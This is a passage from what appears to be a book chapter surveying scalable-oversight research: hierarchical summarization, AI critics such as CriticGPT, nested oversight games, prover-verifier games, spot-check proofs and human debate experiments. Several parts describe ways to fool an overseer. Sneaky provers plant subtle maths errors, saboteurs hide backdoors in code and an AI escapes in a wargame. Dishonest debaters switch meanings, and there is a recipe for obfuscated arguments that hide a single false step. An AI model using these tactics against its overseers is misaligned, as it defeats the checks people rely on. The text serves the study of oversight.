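        └── 200 summaries of passages (up to 128 tokens each)
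                made from about 600 tokens of the book
```

Summarizing the book was split into 224 small tasks, each with an input short enough to read in a few minutes. For background, the model and the person writing or comparing summaries also saw as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once.

Training followed the usual RLHF steps, in which raters first wrote summaries and later compared pairs written by the model. They looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at the higher levels also for larger themes rather than lists of events. Raters read the book only at the bottom level. Higher up, they checked each summary against the summaries it was made from, so they could give full marks to one that faithfully repeated an error in those summaries.

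To evaluate the final summaries, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book in full, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the average human summary was much better.

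### How errors travel up the tree

The full-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to errors accumulating at each level, and their examples show several ways this can happen.

A passage can be ambiguous out of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which had only the passage and some earlier summaries, wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A rater at the next level would have had no reason to doubt it.

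Other information is lost because it looks unimportant when it is summarized. A detail early in a mystery may matter only once the ending is known. Resentment may build slowly through moments that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book. In the tree above, the final summary has fewer than two tokens for each of the 200 passages, so most of each passage has to be dropped, and that choice is made before anyone has seen the whole book. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

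The raters' most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters and credited one with another's actions. Raters agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so the training signal was noisier towards the top of the tree, where errors had already accumulated. A model trained on tasks from the whole tree did no better than one trained only on the first branch, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offered several explanations but could not rule out a simple bug.

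The researchers thought it might have helped to let raters and the model go back to the book when a summary looked contradictory, but they did not try it, partly because GPT-3 could take in so little text. Later models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need it split into parts, but the raters still do because they read no faster than before.

The tree makes a suspected error easy to trace. If the final summary contains a strange claim, a person can follow it down through the levels to the passage it came from. However, nobody in this experiment was assigned to look for such claims.

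### Models that look for flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model both to summarise what a text says on some topic and to write critiques of such summaries. People then looked for as many flaws as they could in summaries of texts a few thousand tokens long. They worked alone half the time, and otherwise saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

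People criticised 78% of the model's own summaries when they had help, compared with 54% when they didn't. This result alone could mean that the critiques led people to make baseless complaints. So the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and record the flaw. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers of these summaries accepted 73% of the criticisms that readers made alone as fair, and 71% of those made with help, so readers with help found more flaws with little loss of accuracy.

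Readers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that took people at most ten minutes. The model had also learned to write critiques by imitating people from the same pool as the readers, so its critiques may mostly have pointed out problems the readers could have noticed themselves.

Saunders and colleagues then asked whether the model could describe every flaw it could detect. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The first used the model's own estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each criticism was, and they chose the answer with the less serious problem. If the model could describe every flaw it detected, the second method should have worked about as well as the first.

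For summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers than its critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same from the smallest models to the largest. On artificial tasks, critiques did worse on a logic puzzle but better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a model might recognise a careless contributor's writing style and lower its estimate without having found any particular mistake. But a gap of this kind is a problem for debate as well as for simple critiques, because a critic that can tell an answer is wrong but can't say where gives the judge nothing to check.

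### Real bugs and invented ones

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code with a much stronger model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Its training also depended on planted errors, with contractors inserting subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describing each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic on those ratings. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it.

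The human reviewers were contractors who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for a critique. For bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. These natural bugs were easier to find, since a person had already caught each of them. McAleese and colleagues did not claim that the critic was better than the best programmers. They thought the contractors did worse mainly because their reviews were shorter, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

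The models also reported many more bugs that did not exist. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both the real bug and some false ones. The researchers could make the critiques longer or shorter by searching through many possible critiques and changing how much the search rewarded length, but they did not know which setting would train the best model. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than contractors working alone. They usually deleted some of the critic's comments and only occasionally added their own.

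When a critic reports a bug that doesn't exist, a judge who can't tell may reject good code, while one who can tell only loses time checking it. The judges who can't tell are also the ones who most need the critic's help.

In another test, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the contractors using critiques rechecked only the answers it had flagged. In about three-quarters of the flagged answers, the contractor found no serious problem.

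McAleese and colleagues measured how well people found bugs and assumed that better ratings would produce a better model. They noted that this could fail because a critic may remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent ones of its own, which training would then exploit. The direct test is to train one model on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it, but they considered that too expensive. Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using an AI judge instead of human contractors and a critic rewarded for winning debates.

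The programs in the 2024 experiment were also short, each contained in a single file. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that depend on many lines working together, which are hard to describe in a comment attached to one line. They could not say at what point the critic would itself need a critic.

### When a chain of overseers helps

Recursive methods depend on chains in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and tries to estimate how often it would work.

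"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get past it, and gives each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In Elo, a system from chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. A player who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers compared these ratings with a rough measure of general ability, each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots. They expected a model's skill in a game to stay flat until it is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once it plays perfectly.

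The models, from 2024 and early 2025, played four games. The last column gives the estimated success rate of nested oversight when the AI at the top is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among the players by discussion and vote | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
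| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Both sides improve, saboteurs faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, the escaping AI barely | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is less impressive than it looks beside the other, much lower figures, because a judge who tosses a coin between two debaters is right half the time. The more encouraging result is that better judges won more often and better debaters did not, although on one of the four question sets neither side's rating changed much. In the code game, stronger saboteurs won more often because they more often produced sabotage that worked, not because they hid it better.

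Adding an overseer to a chain makes each step smaller, so each step is more likely to succeed. But the chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Whether adding an overseer helps overall depends on who has the advantage when overseer and opponent are equally capable.

Suppose that in both roles a model gains one point of skill in the game for each point of general ability. Let *G* be the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the AI at the top, *D* the AI's lead in the game if the two met directly, and *n* the number of steps. At every step the AI being checked then leads its overseer by

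*D* − *G* + *G*/*n*

points. Only the last term shrinks as the chain gets longer. The rest, *D* − *G*, is the lead the AI would have over an equally capable overseer. If it is negative, the game favours overseers.

Engels and colleagues give an example with *D* = 300 and *G* = 500, so an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The table compares this with a game where *D* is still 300 but *G* is 100, which gives the opponent the 200-point advantage. The percentages come from the Elo formula.

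| Steps | Each step, game favours overseer | Whole chain | Each step, game favours opponent | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% | 21% | 1% |

In the first game, two steps succeed slightly more often than one, but adding a third lowers the chance of success. In the second game, every extra step lowers it. A second step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success at each step above the square root of the original chance, which here means from 15% to at least 39%. An overseer advantage of 100 points instead of 200, with *D* unchanged, wouldn't be enough, because two steps would succeed about 13% of the time, compared with 15% for one.

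The steps up the chain differ in difficulty if general ability helps one role more than the other. If it helps opponents more, as in the code game, each step is harder than the one below. If it helps overseers more, later steps are easier, so the first step is the riskiest because it has the weakest overseer.

The calculation also assumes that an AI that has lost to its overseer can then be trusted to oversee the next AI. The four games measure how often an overseer beats an AI that is working against it. They don't test whether the overseer can then make that AI check the next one honestly, which the chain requires.

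## Training solutions that a weaker checker can follow

The overseers in these chains had to check whatever the stronger model produced. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, instead trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker one could check. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones a reader can follow well enough to spot any error. The proposer (the "prover" of the title) and the judge (the "verifier") both came from the GPT-4 family, but the proposer's initial training used about a thousand times as much computation as the judge's. The tasks were grade-school maths problems with known answers.

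### Right answers, unreadable solutions

For comparison, the researchers first rewarded the proposer only for correct final answers. The proposer's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. A grader that checks only the final answer doesn't reward clear steps, so training reinforces whatever makes the answer correct more often, even if it makes the solution harder to read.

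Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily trained ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

### A helpful role and a sneaky one

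The prover-verifier game adds a judge and gives the proposer two roles. Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers train the judge to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier versions of the proposer.
2. They give the proposer a separate set of problems and tell it, at random, to be "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. They reward helpful solutions that are correct and convince the judge, and sneaky solutions that are wrong and convince the judge.
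4. They add the new solutions to the judge's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky proposer correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three, which gave 15 for Shawna and 75 for her father. A judge that only checks the arithmetic would miss the second error.

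The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores 0.5 above average gets a reward of 0.5 if its answer suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −0.5 if it doesn't. A solution at or below average gets −1 whatever its answer. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the right kind of answer over convincing the judge, but it worked worse. They suspected that the two roles had drifted into different writing styles, so the judge could recognise sneaky solutions without checking the maths.

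The game is designed to produce two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful proposer always solves the problem and the judge always accepts its solution. Soundness means the judge rejects every wrong solution that a proposer of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game has an equilibrium exactly when both properties hold, if the judge commits to its strategy first and the proposer can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training may not reach an equilibrium.

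### What legibility cost

In the main test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements. By the final round, they judged the helpful proposer's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written maths. The helpful proposer also solved many more problems than the starting model.

The model trained to write legible solutions still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reported that the legibility method kept half of the accuracy improvement gained by training only for correct answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. Together, these figures would mean that the starting model solved about 40%.

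The judge also became harder to fool. After the first round, newly trained sneaky proposers found no weakness in a judge with a hundredth of the proposer's computing power within the 8,000 training steps they were allowed. But the method depended on the gap in computing power between the judge and the proposer. With a ten-thousandth of the proposer's computing power, the judge was too weak and training became unstable. A judge as large as the proposer did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the proposer could predict its mistakes too easily. Nobody knows where the gap between a human judge and a superhuman AI would fall in this range.

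There is much less evidence that people become harder to fool. The contractors saw the sneaky solutions only in a pilot with ten people, and their accuracy fell from round to round. This may mean that training against a small judge also produces a model that is better at misleading people, but the contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues thought the model's subtle errors could be useful for training critics.

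The sneaky proposer makes the judge more careful during training, but it never argues with the helpful proposer, so someone who later reads a solution has no opponent to point out its flaws. The method also needs an answer key to decide which solutions to reward. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legibility learned on problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

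### A solution is not a record of the reasoning

Part of the tax may arise because the proposer's solution was both the working it used to find the answer and the explanation it gave the judge. Kim and Lee separated these roles. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small judge could check it. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, so if that answer is wrong, the judge should in theory reject the translation.

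On grade-school maths, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in much the same way as Kirchner and colleagues' proposer. That comparison probably overstates the benefit. Kim and Lee acknowledged that their version of the ordinary game gave the proposer no room to work before writing its proof, which could also have lowered its accuracy. The translations became shorter and better organised, but the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether they were easier for a person to check.

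A legible solution also need not show how the model reached its answer. The translator writes the proof after the solver has finished, and its reward does not depend on whether the proof resembles the solver's working. A single model's explanation can also omit how it reached its answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which models' written reasoning left out factors that had biased their answers.

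This matters if the reader wants to know what the model was trying to do, but not if she only wants to know whether a proof is valid, because validity doesn't depend on how the model found the proof. Kirchner and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer a translator, since rewarding a model for how its working looks to a judge might teach it to hide its intentions.

### Spot-checking a single AI

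If the judge can ask questions, she may not need to read the whole solution. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who chooses what to ask. One prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE, as long as the computation is fully specified. The classical proof of this result fails if the computation has to consult something that nobody can write as a program, such as human judgement. Debate solves this by adding a second AI, but then one of the two has to be truthful and as capable as the other.

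Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for cases where one AI is enough. They cite a proof that no method can cover every task. If a result depends on all of a thousand human judgements being right, the judge has to check all thousand.

Their main method is for robust tasks, where the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements is wrong. Roughly, it works like this:

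1. The AI does the whole task and lists every question it would have put to a person, with the answer it expects.
2. It sends the judge a checksum, a short number calculated from the list, which makes it hard to change the list later.
3. It proves that the list leads to the claimed result, using a kind of proof in which the judge reads only a few randomly chosen entries.
4. The judge puts those few questions to a real person and compares the answers.

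A few false entries might go undetected, but they can't change the result of a robust task. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the judge repeats the procedure for each layer of questions. If a fraction ε of the judgements can be wrong without affecting the result, the person answers roughly 1/ε questions per layer, multiplied by a factor that depends on how certain the judge wants to be. When ε is 5%, that is about 20 questions per layer before multiplying by this factor.

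Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption because people make mistakes anyway, and they suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. But this doesn't always help with tasks like their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose the contract has 200 clauses and five lawyers judge each one. Three wrong judgements about the same clause can reverse the result, so it is safe against at most two errors in 1,000 judgements. The formula gives about 500 judgements for the spot check, but one lawyer could read every clause once with 200. Spot checks save much more work when the result depends on the general quality of a document than when one bad clause can change it.

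In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the judge saves a snapshot of the AI, asks a question, then restores the snapshot and asks a different one. The AI has no memory of the first question, which a judge could not achieve with a human witness. Rewinding makes checking more efficient than in earlier single-AI methods, but the task still has to be robust.

### When the person can make mistakes

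Chen and colleagues treat the person's judgements as the definition of a right answer. Zhang and colleagues instead ask what happens when the person does the checking and sometimes gets it wrong. She can verify a claim without seeing inside the model if these conditions hold:

- The claim is definitely true or false, and neither it nor the records it refers to change during the questioning.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers.
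- She carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the AI tries to confuse her.
- If the claim is true and the AI is honest, it usually supplies what the check requires.
- She has time for enough checks.

Let *p* be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *c* the chance that the judge performs the check correctly. A false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − *cp*, and *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. The judge rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once it has passed enough checks to bring this bound below a limit she chose beforehand, such as 5%. Even if the AI is dishonest, the chance that she accepts a false claim stays below that limit.

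A true claim can also fail, because she or the AI could make a mistake at each check. If the AI answers adequately with probability *a*, a true claim passes *n* checks with a guaranteed probability of only (*ac*)ⁿ. More checks therefore protect her from false claims but make her more likely to reject true ones.

Zhang and colleagues try this on a conference schedule. An AI has scheduled ten sessions and claims that there are no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements. For each session, there is one requirement that its speakers and room are available. For each of the 45 pairs of sessions, there are two, that they don't need the same speaker at once and that they don't need the same room at once. She picks a requirement at random, asks the AI to point to the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose the only mistake is that Lee gives a keynote from 10:00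 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. This breaks only one of the 100 requirements, so each random check has a 1% chance of finding it.

The claim is definite, the records are fixed and the chance of exposing an error is known, but the organiser runs out of time. If she gets 90% of her checks right, she needs 332 to reach the 5% limit. Even if she never makes a mistake, she needs 299, though checking the whole list once would take only 100. Questions prompted by the conversation might find Lee's clash sooner, but their chance of doing so is unknown, so they don't count towards the guarantee. If only one question in five is random, she needs 1,663 questions at 90% accuracy.

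The same formulas give very different results when errors are easier to hit. In this table the limit is again 5%, and the AI always answers adequately:

| What is wrong | Chance that one check exposes it | Checks needed, no mistakes | Checks needed, 90% performed correctly | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 requirement in 100 | 1% | 299 | 332 | Almost none |
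| 10 requirements in 100 | 10% | 29 | 32 | 3% |
| A product of two matrices | At least 50% | 5 | 6 | 53% |

The last row uses a known shortcut for checking the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The judge multiplies both the original matrices and the claimed product by the same random column of zeros and ones. If even one number in the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The schedule has no similar shortcut that would let many of the possible checks catch a single error.

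Zhang and colleagues calculated that five of these short checks could meet a 5% limit on false acceptance, but that multiplying the matrices in full would not, because a person is more likely to make a mistake during the longer task. But they assumed the figures for human reliability, and when they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it also met the limit.

They have not tested the method on people. In simulations, one model defended its answer while a weaker model asked whatever questions it chose, rather than using checks with a known chance of exposing an error. The table shows how often the weaker model accepted the first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set covering many fields.

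| Questions | Proposer and questioner | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. In preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) likewise found no significant gain in accuracy from letting a model judge ask questions.

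## Debates between people on physics questions, and flaws nobody can locate

Earlier debate experiments that let the judge ask questions also had disappointing results. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these experiments, which a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People who knew physics stood in for the AIs, and people who didn't were the judges. One debater defended the right answer honestly, while the other defended a wrong answer by any means that worked. Even clever, motivated judges who could question both debaters and took about an hour did not reliably pick the right side.

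### Questions and judges

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a careful grasp of concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and readers must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried hidden-information tests, but preferred physics because the judge has to deal with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts.

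A puzzle about how a slinky behaves caused trouble because videos showed clearly what happens, but none of the debaters could explain why. The team did not expect debate to work for someone whose only argument is "I have seen it happen", so they avoided such questions.

Barnes and colleagues first used online workers as judges, but the workers hurried. The team later selected people who got all five questions right on a reasoning test but at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be hard for them. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because honesty should have a large, systematic advantage if debate works as intended, and a few failures are enough to show that it doesn't. They mostly debated among themselves and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win,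 so their results are mainly tricks and countermeasures rather than success rates.

### Tricks and new rules

In the early debates, people exchanged short messages, and the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of the argument. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question.

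The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters, then objects to the other's argument. The other debater concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. By then the dispute should concern one narrow point.

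A debater can still mislead with claims that are all true but suggest a false conclusion. So the team added to each round the question of which answer the claims support. The honest debater can pursue that question instead of disputing a claim.

Another trick was to stall by repeatedly returning to the same point. Under the revised rules, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose the next subject. Barnes explained in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can do this several times and recover the lost score on reaching the mistake. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses score without finding a mistake that would earn it back. The rule therefore depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is.

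### Questioning an earlier copy

Splitting arguments into short claims made ambiguous wording more useful to the dishonest debater. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't rise because the ice is just filling space that the air used to take up. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the opponent had very little space to explain the switch.

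Barnes and colleagues' solution was cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent is attacking, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The opponent can ask the copy the same question about ten times and show the judge any contradiction.

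Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who is surprised by the opponent's explanation can return to the original statement and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. In the other, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the question.

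In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### An argument too big for either side

Barnes found a limit of real debaters when she argued both sides of a question about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But on the dishonest side, she could argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid moves faster. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

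In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but it has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that neither can find a faulty step. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could apparently build one for every physics question they had been studying.

With their recipe from formal logic, someone can write such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true has to guess. The debater can then use new uncertain statements to split each claim in two, while keeping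 only one false claim in the whole argument. After seven rounds of splitting in all, there are 128 claims, and 127 are true.

The debater looks for sub-claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, would have about even odds of being true if it were wrong, and sound like something an honest person would say.

### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a proposer presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The critic knows the conclusion is false but has to name one step for the judge to check. By guessing, it picks the faulty step in an average of one debate out of 100, and the proposer wins the other 99.

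Suppose another proposer presents a sound argument with 100 steps, and a dishonest critic insists it contains an error somewhere.

| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| What the critic tells the judge | There is an error, but I can't say where | There is an error, but I can't say where |
| Chance that the named step is wrong | 0% | 1% |
| Debates the proposer wins | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

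Training on these verdicts would reward the obfuscated argument almost as much as the sound one. If the judge instead takes the critic's word that an argument contains an error, both proposers lose, and a critic can defeat any long argument by claiming it contains one.

The judge could check more steps, but she would have to check 50 to catch the flaw half the time. She also makes mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 correct steps, the sound argument loses 2% of its debates and the obfuscated one loses about 3%. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments for comparison, they found that a judge would often need to be at least 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable.

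The critic could honestly say that each step is 99% likely to be right. But if the proposer claims certainty and the judge rewards whichever estimate turns out closer, the proposer still wins 99 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano had already replaced wins and losses with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, which makes honesty the better policy on average. Here, though, honesty helps the critic only in the one debate in a hundred where the disputed step is wrong, and only if the judge recognises the error.

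The prime-counting game has the same problem if Bob has to guess which half to dispute. If there is only one error, he reaches it after seven halvings in an average of one game out of 128.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography involving RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest proof also contains an error somewhere.

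They doubted that this lie would succeed. Finding an error in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, and the honest debater might convince the judge that any real error would have been found by now. They could find no similar difference between their honest and dishonest physics arguments.

It is uncertain how often obfuscated arguments would be a problem in practice. Barnes told Filan that the OpenAI team had not robustly demonstrated the problem by experiment. The team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce them, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem when people debated questions about short stories. However, those debaters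 could quote the story as evidence, whereas the OpenAI team had deliberately looked for tricky questions that would expose the limits of debate.

### The same flaw without an opponent

Decomposition has this weakness even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose a person using amplification wants to know whether a number like RSA-2048 has prime factors, and splits the question into 100 ranges. The model can't find factors, but "no" is the right answer for at least 98 of the ranges, so it answers "no" for all of them. The person combines the answers and concludes that the number has no prime factors, and the next model learns to copy her mistake. If she had checked one range at random, she would have had at most a 2% chance of noticing the error.

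A reply in the discussion below *Debate update* describes the general case as splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. The person can't always tell a bad split from a good one without working through the entire tree of subquestions, which amplification is supposed to spare her.

Barnes and Christiano therefore thought obfuscation might limit both methods. A person might still be able to trust an argument too long for her to follow alone, but only if it is small compared with the computation used in training, or if it would hold up even with many wrong steps.

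### What stricter rules would reject

A judge who distrusts every long argument in which each step matters will distrust some honest arguments too. One of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. If 90 of every 100 long arguments are sound, a judge who rejects them all avoids 10 false conclusions but loses 90 true ones. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson can check.

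The judge could instead accept an argument only if its author can vouch for each step. To be 90% sure of a conclusion that depends on 100 independent steps, the author has to be about 99.9% sure of each. In the obfuscated argument, the author can be only 99% sure of each step, but a dishonest author will claim to be surer, and the judge has no easy way to detect this.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) suggests that the critic test the proposer with a question whose answer the critic already knows. In the factoring example, the critic multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the result. Because the critic knows the factors, it can expose a false answer. But the proposer might say "I don't know", and a reply under the post concedes that this counts against it only if the test problem is about as hard as the original,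 which nobody had found a useful way to define. For some problems, the critic can't make a test question with a known answer.

Vouching also excludes knowledge that comes from experience. In Barnes's example, one debater has learned from many problems that reasoning about energy works better than reasoning about forces, but has no other argument for this. The debater could cite the method's success on every past problem, but a trained model doesn't retain a record of them all. A rule requiring a justification for each step would exclude the debater's advice even when it is right.

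A commenter on *Debate update* proposed having both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano had considered something similar, and someone agreed in a reply that it works when the argument is short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that for code, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection beforehand. The method would not work for true claims whose arguments are too long to write out.

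The judge could also reject only fragile arguments, those that a few errors would overturn. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the proposer says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported, and a critic who picks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie. If the proposer says that 50 papers support it, a single misreported paper may be enough to make the claim false, in which case the critic's chance falls to one in 50.

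Rejecting the 50-paper argument protects the judge from a lie she would probably miss. But if 50 papers do support the claim, the proposer loses despite telling the truth. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, given how imprecise human judgements are. Prover-estimator debate, a set of rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to avoid obfuscation, also gives up some correct but delicate arguments.

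## Debate rules with mathematical guarantees

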